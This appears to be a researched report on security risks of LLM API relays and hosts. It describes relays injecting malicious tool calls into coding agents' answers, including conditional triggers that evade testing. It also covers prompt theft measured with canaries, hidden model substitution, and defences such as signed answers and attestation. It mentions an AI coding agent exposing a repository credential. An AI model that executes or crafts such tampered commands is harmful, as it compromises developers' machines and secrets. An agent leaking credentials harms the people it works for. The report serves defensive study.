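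Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 relays on Taobao, Xianyu (a second-hand marketplace) and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account with each relay and ran a coding agent through it on realistic tasks in a sandbox. They carried out every tool call that came back and recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious runs.

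The traffic also contained canaries, which are planted links or credentials whose use proves that someone read the message containing them. These canaries were keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts and to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

| What the relay did | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions (included above) | 0 | 2 |
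| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The count of malicious relays is conservative, because the researchers included a relay only if it had swapped in a command or software package that an attacker controlled. The two most worrying relays were malicious only under certain conditions. One behaved properly for the first 50 requests. The other altered answers only when the agent was running commands without asking its user and the project was written in the programming languages Rust or Go. A customer who tested either relay with ten questions would have found nothing wrong, and the researchers could have missed relays with other conditions in the same way.

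The table doesn't show that paid relays are safer. One of the 28 paid relays was malicious (3.6%), compared with eight of the 400 free ones (2%), but with so few paid relays, the true share among them could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The absence of AWS credential misuse among paid relays is also weak evidence. If they misused credentials as often as free ones (17 in 400), a sample of 28 would still contain no cases about 30% of the time.

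These figures cover the cheap end of the market. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the researchers left out relays that serve large companies or accept customers by invitation. An outside test result also reflects the whole chain of suppliers, so some of the nine relays may have passed on an edit made by a supplier.

### Traffic that ends up with strangers

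A relay can also expose its customers by buying access from untrustworthy sellers. To study this, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that relay operators use. Other people ran 100 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) through the key, in usage that included more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether relay operators or someone else had taken the key. Either way, the developers behind those sessions were sending their work through a stranger's account.

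The researchers also set up decoy relays with known weaknesses or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. These drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of that was probably routine scanning, but other people built the decoys into working relay chains. About two billion tokens passed through the decoys, and the researchers could see 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking for approval. A malicious operator in the researchers' position could have altered commands in those sessions without having to time or disguise the changes.

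The decoy model server that Ullrich discussed in September was absorbed in much the same way, so it is less likely that Liu and colleagues were simply unlucky. Security Arsenal reports that the people who relabelled the decoy also listed it in directories of free AI services, and that a real coding agent then connected. According to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, the agent sent its session history, the output of file commands and a list of the tools it could use on the developer's machine. The decoy sent back no commands, but a hostile operator could have learned from that list exactly which ones the agent could carry out.

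### What an agent can do to protect itself

Liu and colleagues built their own malicious relay to see whether agents notice altered tool calls. They sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. None of the four checked whether the answer was the one the model had produced. The altered calls arrived in a valid form every time in the basic attack, and 99.6% of the time when the relay swapped one software package for another. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the agents from carrying them out.

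Fu and colleagues took up that question in July 2026 and followed the altered answers through to the commands that ran. They wrote 400 malicious samples at four levels of subtlety:

1. The relay discards the model's answer and sends only the malicious tool call, with no explanation.
2. It keeps the whole answer and adds the malicious call at the end.
3. It also rewrites the explanation, so that the added call sounds like part of the plan.
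4. It has a model write the answer again from the start. For each token, it mixes the probabilities the model gives with and without the malicious instruction, which keeps the wording close to that of a genuine answer.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode all failed at every level. Since even a bare command with no explanation got through, an attacker needs the subtler versions only when someone is reviewing the answers. Fu and colleagues then gave Claude Code a list of permitted actions and, separately, a second model to review each answer. Both helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attacks. If the reviewing model's own queries go through the same relay, the relay can alter its verdict too.

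Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can install without the provider's help. Crosley reports the results, which all come from artificial examples the researchers generated.

| Defence | Altered command | Swapped software package | Attack that waits for a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block commands that download or install anything not on a list | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
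| Score each tool call for suspicious features | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Keep a permanent log | Record only | Record only | Record only | None |

The blocking rule works well only if the attacker doesn't know about it. It failed every time in a further test, in which the attacker either put the malicious file on a permitted website or placed a script on the machine in advance and ran it with a harmless-looking command. The rule needs a list of permitted packages as well as permitted websites, because a swapped package comes from the same trusted library as the real one. In Claude Code, a developer can install such a rule as a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call. But if the hook crashes or takes too long, Claude Code continues without it, and a mistyped file path disables it without warning. Crosley therefore recommends checking that the hook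 really ran.

The scoring method would be hard to use in practice. An agent that makes 200 tool calls a day would set off about 13 false alarms, and people who see that many will stop reading them. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the method caught only 43.5% of altered commands and almost no swapped packages.

After an incident, a log shows which sessions went through a bad relay and which credentials those sessions contained, though it can't prevent the incident. Each entry takes only about 1.26 kilobytes, so keeping a log has little downside if the developer removes secrets from it and stores it where the relay can't reach it.

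The blocking rule is the best of the three defences for now, and it is worth having against careless attackers. None of the three can establish that a tool call came from the model, because that would require a signature from the provider. They also don't protect against copying.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Canaries can reveal copying if whoever made the copy tries to use its contents. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, used this method on a far larger scale than Liu and colleagues and tested well-known commercial services. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts from July to November 2026, containing links and credentials that no legitimate system would use.

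UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that the researchers put each secret in a single request to a single provider, so any use of a secret showed which request someone had read. To find out which company in a chain was responsible, they sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets were used. They also looked for companies' names in error messages and watched which machines fetched images mentioned in a prompt. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that they mapped about 2,000 routes this way, hundreds of which included a system they couldn't identify.

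The most serious finding was that intruders had been copying prompts at at least three hosting companies. The earliest case began in mid-July. In the worst one, thieves took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, tried some of them within hours, and made tens of thousands of requests with them. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to turn on the AI models that Amazon sells, and created their own user accounts so they could return. None of the three hosts knew about the theft until Dragos told them. Moore concluded that the intruder at one host must have been reading traffic at the entrance to its system, because some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran.

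The second finding was that resellers on an AI marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts without breaking into anything, by using the ordinary logging functions of their software. Some resellers passed the prompts to people who then tried the credentials in them.

The third concerned privacy settings. From July to October, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the planted links in more than half of the requests sent to its models. The share was about two thirds among requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", which means that the provider promises to store nothing, so the settings evidently gave no protection against this. Prompts sent to some American hosts that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names MiniMax as the company that received the data,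 through Atlas Cloud, Novita, StreamLake and OpenRouter.

An automated system may open every link it comes across while handling a request, so an opened link doesn't prove spying. But that doesn't explain visits made long after the request. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after the researchers sent it, and that several other devices opened afterwards. Another link turned up in a company's internal chat. In both cases, somebody had kept at least part of the prompt.

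The published accounts don't include the total number of providers the researchers tested, so nobody can calculate a rate from "at least three". The true number may also be higher, because anyone who stole source code or business plans without using the planted keys and links would have left no trace.

### The hosts' explanations

Dragos published its findings on 19 November. Over the following days, several hosts explained what had happened on their side. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* collects their statements.

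Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for one of its GitHub code repositories. A third party used the credential to download stored samples of prompts that customers had sent in June and July to three open-weight models: MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The thief could take them only because Together AI had kept them. A promise to store nothing prevents this kind of loss if the host honours it, but it wouldn't have prevented the break-in at another host, Phala, where the intruder compromised a server that was processing live requests.

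An internal routing mistake at Novita sent some requests for MiniMax models, including requests that came through OpenRouter, to MiniMax's own API from 28 May to 11 November. Those customers had chosen a host, or had let OpenRouter choose one, but their prompts went to another company. Checking the answers would have done little to reveal this, because MiniMax's API presumably returned genuine MiniMax answers. Novita's account fits what Moore's team saw when prompts sent to American hosts led to visits from a Chinese laboratory. It doesn't explain all of those visits, since Root.cz lists other intermediaries too.

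OpenRouter said that nobody had broken into its own systems and that the leaks were at the hosts. It removed three hosts, notified customers who might be affected, and suspended the zero-retention label on 125 endpoints until they pass new checks, in some cases only as a precaution. A fourth host, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models while it runs security tests.

Reports disagree on whether OpenRouter named the three hosts it removed. ENTER.CO, which lists OpenRouter's official statement among its sources, identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. So does IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which follows a BleepingComputer report. But Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them, and that the three companies' disclosures have no stated link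 to the removals. The identification is probably right, since the number matches and two outlets trace it to official or first-hand reporting, but what the hosts admitted about their own systems doesn't depend on it.

### What a zero-retention label is worth

OpenRouter's defence is partly fair, but many customers had relied on its labels to choose a host. According to OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention*, turning the setting on limits a customer's queries to endpoints whose policy is to store nothing. OpenRouter disclosed on its data policies page that the labels came from the hosts' terms of service. The setting therefore selected hosts by their stated policies, and before November OpenRouter seems to have had no routine way to check whether hosts followed them.

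Other relays also have the difficulty that, in Moore's words, a privacy flag "only binds the first hop". Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* explains that the independent operators on its network report which provider they use, and that Tangle can't verify these reports. When a customer asks for zero retention, Tangle therefore excludes these operators and uses only providers that have agreed to delete the data. This is stricter, but a provider can still break such an agreement unintentionally, as Novita's mistake would have done.

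OpenRouter now plans to send canaries through its hosts permanently, which is an improvement. The canaries can catch a host that forwards prompts to a company that opens links, or an intruder who tries stolen keys. They will miss anyone who copies prompts without opening the links or trying the keys.

Customers can do the same on a small scale by planting false credentials in the files their agents read and treating any use of them as a break-in. Dragos also recommends choosing hosts by name instead of accepting a relay's default selection, and avoiding marketplaces with steep discounts. Both are sensible, but neither would have protected a customer who had deliberately picked Novita. For confidential work, customers are better off buying directly from a major provider or running a model in-house. Buying directly leaves one company to trust and one contract to enforce, but the customer loses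 the relay's fallback and often its low price.

Removing passwords and keys from prompts helps whichever route the prompts take. The filter has to run on the customer's own machines, because the relay would receive the secrets before a filter there could remove them. The filter also detects only text that looks like a key, so it doesn't remove source code or customer records.

### When the relay is one's own

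Companies that run LiteLLM themselves have no outside relay operator to worry about, but they must trust whoever can publish a new version. Fu and colleagues count over 240 million downloads of LiteLLM's packaged version for servers, though the number of users is far smaller because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

On 24 March 2026, somebody put malicious code into LiteLLM. Fu and colleagues identify the malicious releases as versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs get their components. Sacra's *AI Routing Is a Trust Product* lists cloud credentials, server login keys, model API keys, and the settings that programs keep in memory among the things the code could steal. Fu and colleagues add cryptocurrency wallets.

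Liu and colleagues and Crosley disagree about how the attacker got in. Liu and colleagues call it dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the name of a component that a company uses internally, and the company's computers fetch the public one by mistake. Crosley says the attacker stole a token, a credential for publishing on PyPI as LiteLLM, through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses. The version numbers support Crosley's explanation, because they show that the malicious code came out as new releases of LiteLLM itself. Publishing those requires LiteLLM's own credentials, whereas dependency confusion works by imitating a package that the attacker has no right to publish.

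A company can prevent dependency confusion by specifying where its computers fetch each component. That wouldn't have helped in March, because the malicious releases came from the right place under the right name. A company could have kept them out by installing only a fixed version whose fingerprint it had already recorded, as long as nobody approved the update before the theft became known.

The reports describe stolen credentials and mention no altered answers. But Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a relay's software can rewrite every tool call that passes through it. If a company sent all its agents' traffic through one relay, the attacker could have rewritten every developer's commands.

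## Can a user check which model and which machine produced an answer?

A relay supplies both the model name on an answer and the bill, so neither is good evidence of which model ran. Without anyone else's cooperation, a customer can only test the answers.

### Testing from outside

The customer sends the same questions to the relay and to a trusted copy of the model, usually the developer's own API, and compares the results. The most useful questions are those the real model nearly always gets right and cheaper models often get wrong.

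Wu and colleagues tested a relay, which they call R01, that offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They collected 125 answers from the relay and 125 from Anthropic. Anthropic's answers contained one mistake and the relay's contained 37. If the same model had answered both times, each of the 38 mistakes would have been about equally likely to come from either side. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 37 to 1 would then be about the same as that of getting at least 37 heads or at least 37 tails in 38 coin tosses, which is 2 × 39/2³⁸, or less than one in a billion. Wu and colleagues use Fisher's exact test, which refines this calculation by taking the total number of answers into account.

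The number of queries a customer needs depends on how far the relay's accuracy falls below the real model's. Suppose the real model gets 99% of the questions right and the substitute gets 70%. The customer wants an 80% chance of detecting the substitution and accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest relay. The table gives the approximate number of queries needed with Fisher's test.

| Share of queries the substitute answers | Relay's overall accuracy | Queries needed to each endpoint |
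|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 30 |
| 50% | 84.5% | 70 |
| 25% | 91.8% | 160 |
| 10% | 96.1% | 510 |

A relay that substitutes one query in ten is therefore about 17 times as expensive to catch as one that substitutes them all.

These numbers are valid only if every answer is independent. Wu and colleagues asked 25 questions five times each, and a model that misses a question once will probably miss it again, so their 125 answers provide less information than answers to 125 different questions would. They acknowledge that this makes their probabilities too optimistic, but it hardly affects the result for R01. Even if the repeats had added no information, the relay would have missed about seven of the 25 questions and Anthropic none, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

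### What 20 relays delivered

R01 was one of 20 relays in the study. Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more. Each relay offered Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or both. To choose the questions, Wu and colleagues tried 96 candidates on the two real models and on three cheaper models. They kept a question only if the real model usually got it right and at least two of the cheaper models usually got it wrong.

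They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays for answers that differed from the official ones, and two of the other ten. A difference that large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is only suggestive evidence that cheap relays are worse. The size of the gap also varied widely among the flagged relays. R20 got 40.9% of the Opus questions right when Anthropic got all of them right, whereas R19 was flagged for a gap of less than six percentage points.

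Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 pairs of relay and model. Seven pairs gained or lost a flag. R02, which charged the official price, was slightly ahead of OpenAI on the Astra questions in the first round and 25 points behind in the second. R08 improved from 18 points behind to less than one. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because the study didn't measure how often flags change when the relay stays the same. Still, a customer who tested R02 or R08 only once would have been misled.

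A flag doesn't prove substitution, because a relay can also make a genuine model's answers worse by changing its settings, reusing old answers or adding instructions to the query. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. They may have been adding long instructions of their own, or just inflating the count. At one of them, R11, the account balance showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens. Anyone with an official account can make this check by sending the same request to the relay and the official API and comparing the token counts.

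Wu and colleagues also looked for malicious additions in 3,332 answers to requests for code and setup instructions, and confirmed none. If the answers were independent, the true rate in this sample was probably below 0.1%. Liu and colleagues did find altered tool calls in complete agent sessions. Wu and colleagues sent only single, harmless requests, which may not have triggered an attack. Four relays returned tool calls when the request had explicitly forbidden them, though none did so in the second round. An agent program should enforce its own ban on tools because it can't count on the relay to pass the ban along.

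### Diluted and disguised substitutes

Wu and colleagues measured how well their test detects dilution, where a substitute model answers only some of the queries, by running it on mixtures of official answers and answers from cheaper models. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 simulated relays that the test flagged.

| Real model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
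|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

The last row shows the realistic danger. Luna is a cheaper model from the same family as Astra, and a relay could replace a quarter of Astra's answers with Luna's and go undetected 96% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate how well the test works, because Wu and colleagues chose the questions using answers from the same substitute models.

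The test also can't distinguish dilution from complete replacement. R01's 70.4% could come from a mediocre model that answered every query, or from a hopeless one that answered about 29% of them while the real model answered the rest.

More queries don't help if the relay can detect the test, because it can route anything that looks like a quiz question to the real model and everything else to a cheap one. A customer can make detection harder by keeping the questions private, wording them like ordinary work and sending them from the usual account over several weeks. The customer also needs access to the official API for comparison, which some relay customers can't get.

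Fingerprinting identifies a model by patterns in its replies, whether or not the replies are correct. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, one model might return 42 a fifth of the time, while another returns 73 most often. A few hundred short replies give a frequency profile, which the customer compares with the profiles of known models. This costs little per query, and a tool called IRIS uses such profiles to look for services that substitute a different model on only some requests. Fingerprinting can only identify a model whose profile somebody has already recorded.

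A relay can also fake a profile. Wu and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a method that fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint. A matching fingerprint is therefore weak evidence when the relay has a reason to cheat and knows which test the customer will use. Fingerprinting is more useful for catching careless operators or configuration mistakes.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests limited to the text of the answers have difficulty detecting subtle changes, such as a compressed copy of the same model. The probabilities that a model assigns to each token give a stronger test, but many services don't reveal them.

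Customers can check open-weight models more easily because they can run a trusted copy themselves. With Token-DiFR, the provider's copy and the customer's use the same starting value for their random choices, so the customer can compare the outputs token by token instead of comparing averages over hundreds of answers.

None of these tests can tell which machine or company answered, so they would probably have missed Novita's forwarding of requests to MiniMax.

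### Signed answers

A provider could settle much of this by signing each answer. It would keep a private signing key and publish the matching public key, which clients would have to fetch directly from the provider and not through the relay. A useful signature would work like this:

1. The provider computes a fingerprint of the exact query it received, using a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes completely if the text does.
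2. It does the same for the whole answer, including the tool calls.
3. It signs both fingerprints together with the model's name, the time and a random number that the client put in the query.
4. The client computes the fingerprints again from the query it sent and the answer it received, and checks them and the other details against the signature.

The client has to treat a missing signature as a failure, since otherwise the relay could simply remove it.

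| What the relay does | What the client finds |
|---|---|
| Adds a command to the answer | The answer's fingerprint doesn't match |
| Adds hidden instructions to the query | The query's fingerprint doesn't match |
| Uses a cheaper model from the same provider | The signature names the cheaper model |
| Uses another company's model | There is no valid signature from the provider |
| Returns an old answer to the same question | The time and random number are wrong |
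| Copies the query | Nothing |

Signatures would therefore stop the altered tool calls that every coding agent in Liu and colleagues' tests accepted. They wouldn't make queries private, because the relay still has to read a query to forward it.

Signatures would also complicate some honest services. A relay that converts answers from one company's format to another's breaks the signature unless it also passes along the original. Providers usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, but a signature over the whole answer can come only at the end, so an agent would have to hold back each tool call until then. The signature also shows only which model the provider claims to have run, so a dishonest provider could sign a false model name.

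According to BlockBeats' *Solayer Founder Reveals LLM Supply Chain Major Security Flaw* (2026), no provider enforced this kind of protection between the client and the model in April 2026. In November, Wu and colleagues still described signed answers as needing a provider's support, and their own checks on the public APIs couldn't authenticate the model. Customers of the largest developers therefore probably can't verify signed answers yet. Some smaller hosts do offer them. Phala's product page *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, for example, advertises a signed receipt with hashes for each request.

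### How attestation works

Attestation replaces the host's word with a statement signed by the hardware. It relies on an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a processor or a whole virtual machine that the rest of the computer can't read or change. Even the machine's administrator can't look inside. Xie and colleagues explain the parts of the procedure, which a client can put together as follows:

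1. The host publishes the source code of the software that will handle queries. Anyone can build it and compute the fingerprint of the result, called its measurement.
2. The server loads the software into an enclave, and the hardware measures what it has loaded.
3. The client connects and sends a fresh random number.
4. The enclave puts the random number and the public key of its TLS connection into a document. The hardware adds the measurement and signs the document with a key that traces back to the chip's maker, such as Intel or AMD.
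5. The client checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published one, and checks that the random number and TLS key belong to this connection.
6. Only then does the client send its query.

The random number prevents the host from reusing an old attestation. The TLS key prevents it from showing a genuine attestation from one machine while another machine receives the query. An impostor who hijacked the route and obtained a certificate would fail at step 5, because they couldn't produce an attestation for their own TLS key.

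The measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe, so somebody has to read the code. The attestation also covers only what the hardware measured. A model's weights are usually too large to include in the measured software, so the server loads them separately. The attestation covers the model only if the measured software checks the weights file against a known fingerprint before using it.

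The program that checks the attestation can also be wrong. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (2026) describes a flaw in dcap-qvl, Phala's library for checking attestations from Intel hardware. The library downloaded the data that identifies Intel's genuine signing component but didn't verify the signature on that data. An attacker could forge the data and make the library accept a signing component that didn't come from Intel. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and version 0.3.9 fixed it.

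### A relay that can't read the traffic

Xie and colleagues use attestation to stop the relay operator from accessing the traffic. In their design, AEGIS, the enclave contains only the code that carries queries and answers. The operator's ordinary server still checks customers' accounts, chooses which provider account to use and keeps the billing records.

A small program on the customer's machine checks the enclave's attestation before it sends anything. The enclave then asks the operator's server which account to use, and receives an account name and a provider key. None of the 18 fields that the enclave and the server exchange can hold a network address or any part of the query. The providers' addresses are part of the measured code, so the operator can't redirect the query by changing a setting. An attacker can do that with an ordinary relay. The enclave forwards the query and returns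 the answer, both unchanged. The operator receives the number of tokens, the response time, and whether the request succeeded.

Providers don't have to do anything new, which is the design's main advantage over signed answers. Earlier attested relays let the client check the attestation only after sending the query, according to Xie and colleagues.

Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on an ordinary relay and on AEGIS: altering a command, swapping a software package, altering answers only when a trigger condition was met, and copying credentials. All four succeeded on the ordinary relay, but AEGIS blocked them all. It added about six milliseconds per request, or about 1.2 seconds a day for an agent that makes 200 requests, which is too small a delay to be a reason to reject it.

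The code that handles the traffic is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer or their coding agent to review. In a small trial, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the design's rules in the code. One coding agent found eight and another found all ten. That is encouraging, but a single violation like the two the first agent missed could expose every query.

The operator still learns the length and timing of each query and answer, which can reveal something about their content. AEGIS also assumes that the provider is honest and runs the right model. The enclave authenticates the provider by an ordinary TLS certificate, and the design explicitly does not cover certificates issued to the wrong party. Someone who hijacked a provider's route and got a certificate for its name, as the attacker did to Virtualizor in August, could therefore read the queries the enclave sends.

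The relays that most need this are the least likely to adopt it, because operators who resell access from stolen keys or keep copies of conversations would lose their business if they ran it. Companies that share a relay among their own staff are more likely to use it, as are commercial relays that want to distinguish themselves.

### Checking the computation afterwards

Some methods check the model's computation directly. Wu and colleagues briefly describe AFTUNE, which divides a record of the computation into blocks and verifies a sample of them inside an enclave. Sampling works well against a host that uses the wrong model throughout, because almost any block would reveal the substitution. If only 1% of the blocks are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong block (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. SVIP has the host return some of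 the model's internal values, which the client checks with a secret test.

The host has to cooperate in both cases. A check after the event is enough for a customer who wants to know whether they got the model they paid for, but it comes too late for an agent that has already run a command. Wu and colleagues point out that such a check also doesn't protect the answer from changes on its way back to the customer.

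### The Phala breach

Phala sells access to open-weight models that run only on attested hardware. One of its resellers, OLLM (2025), promised in a press release to provide an attestation for every workload, with a speed loss of about 0.5% to 5%. OLLM gave the example of a bank that could prove that neither the cloud provider nor the model's host could see its data.

In October 2026, an intruder got into a Phala server that was handling requests from OpenRouter for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. According to ENTER.CO, Phala dates the break-in to 21 and 22 October and says it may have lasted until 8 November. The intruder also obtained credentials from the affected virtual machines. The dates overlap with those of the largest theft of planted keys in the Dragos study.

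The attested hardware seems to have failed because Phala wasn't using it properly. Citing Phala's incident report, Miller (2026) says in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The intruder also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave. Miller, who reviews such systems as a volunteer, thinks a properly used enclave should have stopped the attack. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic passing through software in this mode.

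It is unclear whether the server could still produce an attestation in bypass mode, or what that attestation would have covered. If it produced none, or one that showed the bypass, a client following the procedure above would have refused to send its query. In that case attestation would have worked, but nobody acted on the result. If the attestation looked normal, the measurement left out a setting that determined whether the enclave protected anything. That would be worse, because even a customer who checked the attestation would have had no warning.

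Customers who came through OpenRouter had little chance to check. Their TLS connection ended at OpenRouter, so OpenRouter would have had to verify Phala's attestation on their behalf before forwarding each query. On its product page for the affected model, Phala now lists an attested connection among the available evidence and tells customers to use a client that verifies it. If most clients never check this evidence, a host has little reason to notice when it is missing.

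Phala has also left a default meant for local testing in place elsewhere. In a security update, it acknowledges that its software by default skipped the certificate check when contacting the service that supplies data for verifying attestations. The update also adds a fresh random number to the checks on Phala's public verification page. A start-up check that the graphics processor is in its protected mode was planned but not yet in place.

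Phala reports that in an earlier incident, in June, an attacker used a flaw in its cloud service to replace the start-up script on other customers' virtual machines. The new script ran when the machines restarted and copied their secrets to the attacker's server. The attack didn't involve the enclave's protection. The hardware and the attestation chain were sound, but Phala's ordinary web service controlled who could change what ran on them.

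Phala lost most of its traffic because of the October breach. According to Miller, OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and has sent none since 11 November. Miller lists the three hosts OpenRouter removed as Atlas Cloud, GMICloud and Phala. ENTER.CO's list has only Phala in common with Miller's, so its other two names are less certain than they first appeared.

### Attested software with a flaw in it

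NEAR AI, another host that sells attested access, had a break-in at about the same time for a different reason. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models inside its enclaves. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests on one server as the model processed them, including ones that customers had marked confidential. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents running outside the enclave.

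In Miller's reconstruction, the intruder got in through SGLang's administrative function for updating a model's weights, where data sent to the function can run as code. Operators are supposed to protect this function with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. It relied on another program, a proxy, to block outside requests, but a flaw in the proxy let one through.

The enclave was running exactly the software that NEAR AI had published. A client that checked the attestation before or during the attack would have found nothing wrong, because the measurement describes the software as the hardware loaded it and does not change when an intruder later alters what that software does. This limit is more fundamental than Phala's mistake, which a correct configuration would have avoided.

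Publishing the code gave outsiders a chance to find the problem. teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing each release since July. It noted in August that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. But it missed the two flaws that the intruder combined. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that NEAR AI and Phala use, a 2025 audit of a shared component called dstack. NEAR AI's software is also far larger than the 851 lines in AEGIS, because it has to run a model and not just forward bytes.

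A reseller can undo the protection as well. Venice, which resells attested models, offers to encrypt queries from the customer to the enclave. But the key for encrypting the answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it every time. An insider at Venice could substitute their own key and read the answers. A researcher who goes by KTibow reported this in November. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed it.

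### Which machine, and where?

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip is running certain software, but not who owns the machine or where it is. In October 2025, after researchers had shown an attack on DDR5 memory, Phala conceded that attestation doesn't prove where software runs "or who can touch it".

Physical access matters because the host's staff are the people most able to open the machine, and the host is the company that attestation should restrain. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) reported an attack on enclaves from both Intel and AMD. The attacker needs control of the server and a small device, called an interposer, attached to its memory, so a dishonest hosting company can carry out the attack but a distant thief can't. The device feeds old encrypted data back to the processor in place of the current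 data.

Several groups are trying to tie an attested machine to a known data centre. Phala gives each server a unique hardware identity and lets customers check it against a list of approved machines and locations, a scheme called Proof of Cloud. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, this kind of scheme relies on witnesses and works even if the cloud company doesn't take part. A cloud company could instead vouch for its own machines in the attestation, but Google Cloud's attestations contained no real endorsement of that kind for Intel's or AMD's enclaves. Customers relying on Proof of Cloud must therefore trust the people who inspected the machine, and trust that nobody has opened it since.

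Miller reports that two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also published papers on running models inside attested hardware, and that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service. A customer who buys directly from one of these developers already has to trust it with their queries, so attestation would mainly limit what the developer's staff, its cloud partners and an intruder could see.

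## How can downloaded model weights be replaced on the way?

Attestation can show that a server is running the right software, but the model's answers also depend on the weights file that the software loads. A company that runs an open-weight model usually downloads this file by name from a hub, or registry, such as Hugging Face, so anyone who controls which file that name points to can choose which model the company runs.

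### How a server gets its weights

On the Hugging Face hub, a model's name consists of an account and a title, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. A typical download goes like this:

1. A program sends the model's name to the registry. The registry's address comes from a setting called HF_ENDPOINT, which is huggingface.co by default, according to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*.
2. The registry finds the repository with that name. It contains the weights, configuration files and sometimes program code.
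3. The program downloads the files. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* explains that it gets the latest version unless it asks for a particular one.
4. It stores the files in a local cache, with a separate folder for each version, and loads the model from there.

HF_ENDPOINT, which sets the server that Hugging Face models are downloaded from, carries the same risk as a coding agent's base address. Whoever runs that server can send a different file. People have equally good reasons to change the setting. Some companies run a private hub, and MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets* recommends mirrors to users whose network can't always reach Hugging Face.

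An attacker can also divert the download without changing any settings. The closest real case is the malicious Virtualizor update, which was delivered over a hijacked connection. A program downloading weights over such a connection would also accept a replacement file unless it checked the file itself.

### Names that change hands

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes a simpler method that needs no network access. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. Somebody else can register it and upload a different model under the original model's name. Every program that downloads the model by name then receives the new one.

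If the owner deletes the account, downloads fail until someone takes the name, so users have a chance to notice. A transfer is more dangerous because downloads are never interrupted. Suppose a company buys a smaller one, moves the smaller company's models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face forwards requests for the old names to the new ones. But if a stranger registers the old account name and recreates the models, users who request the old names get the stranger's files instead of being forwarded.

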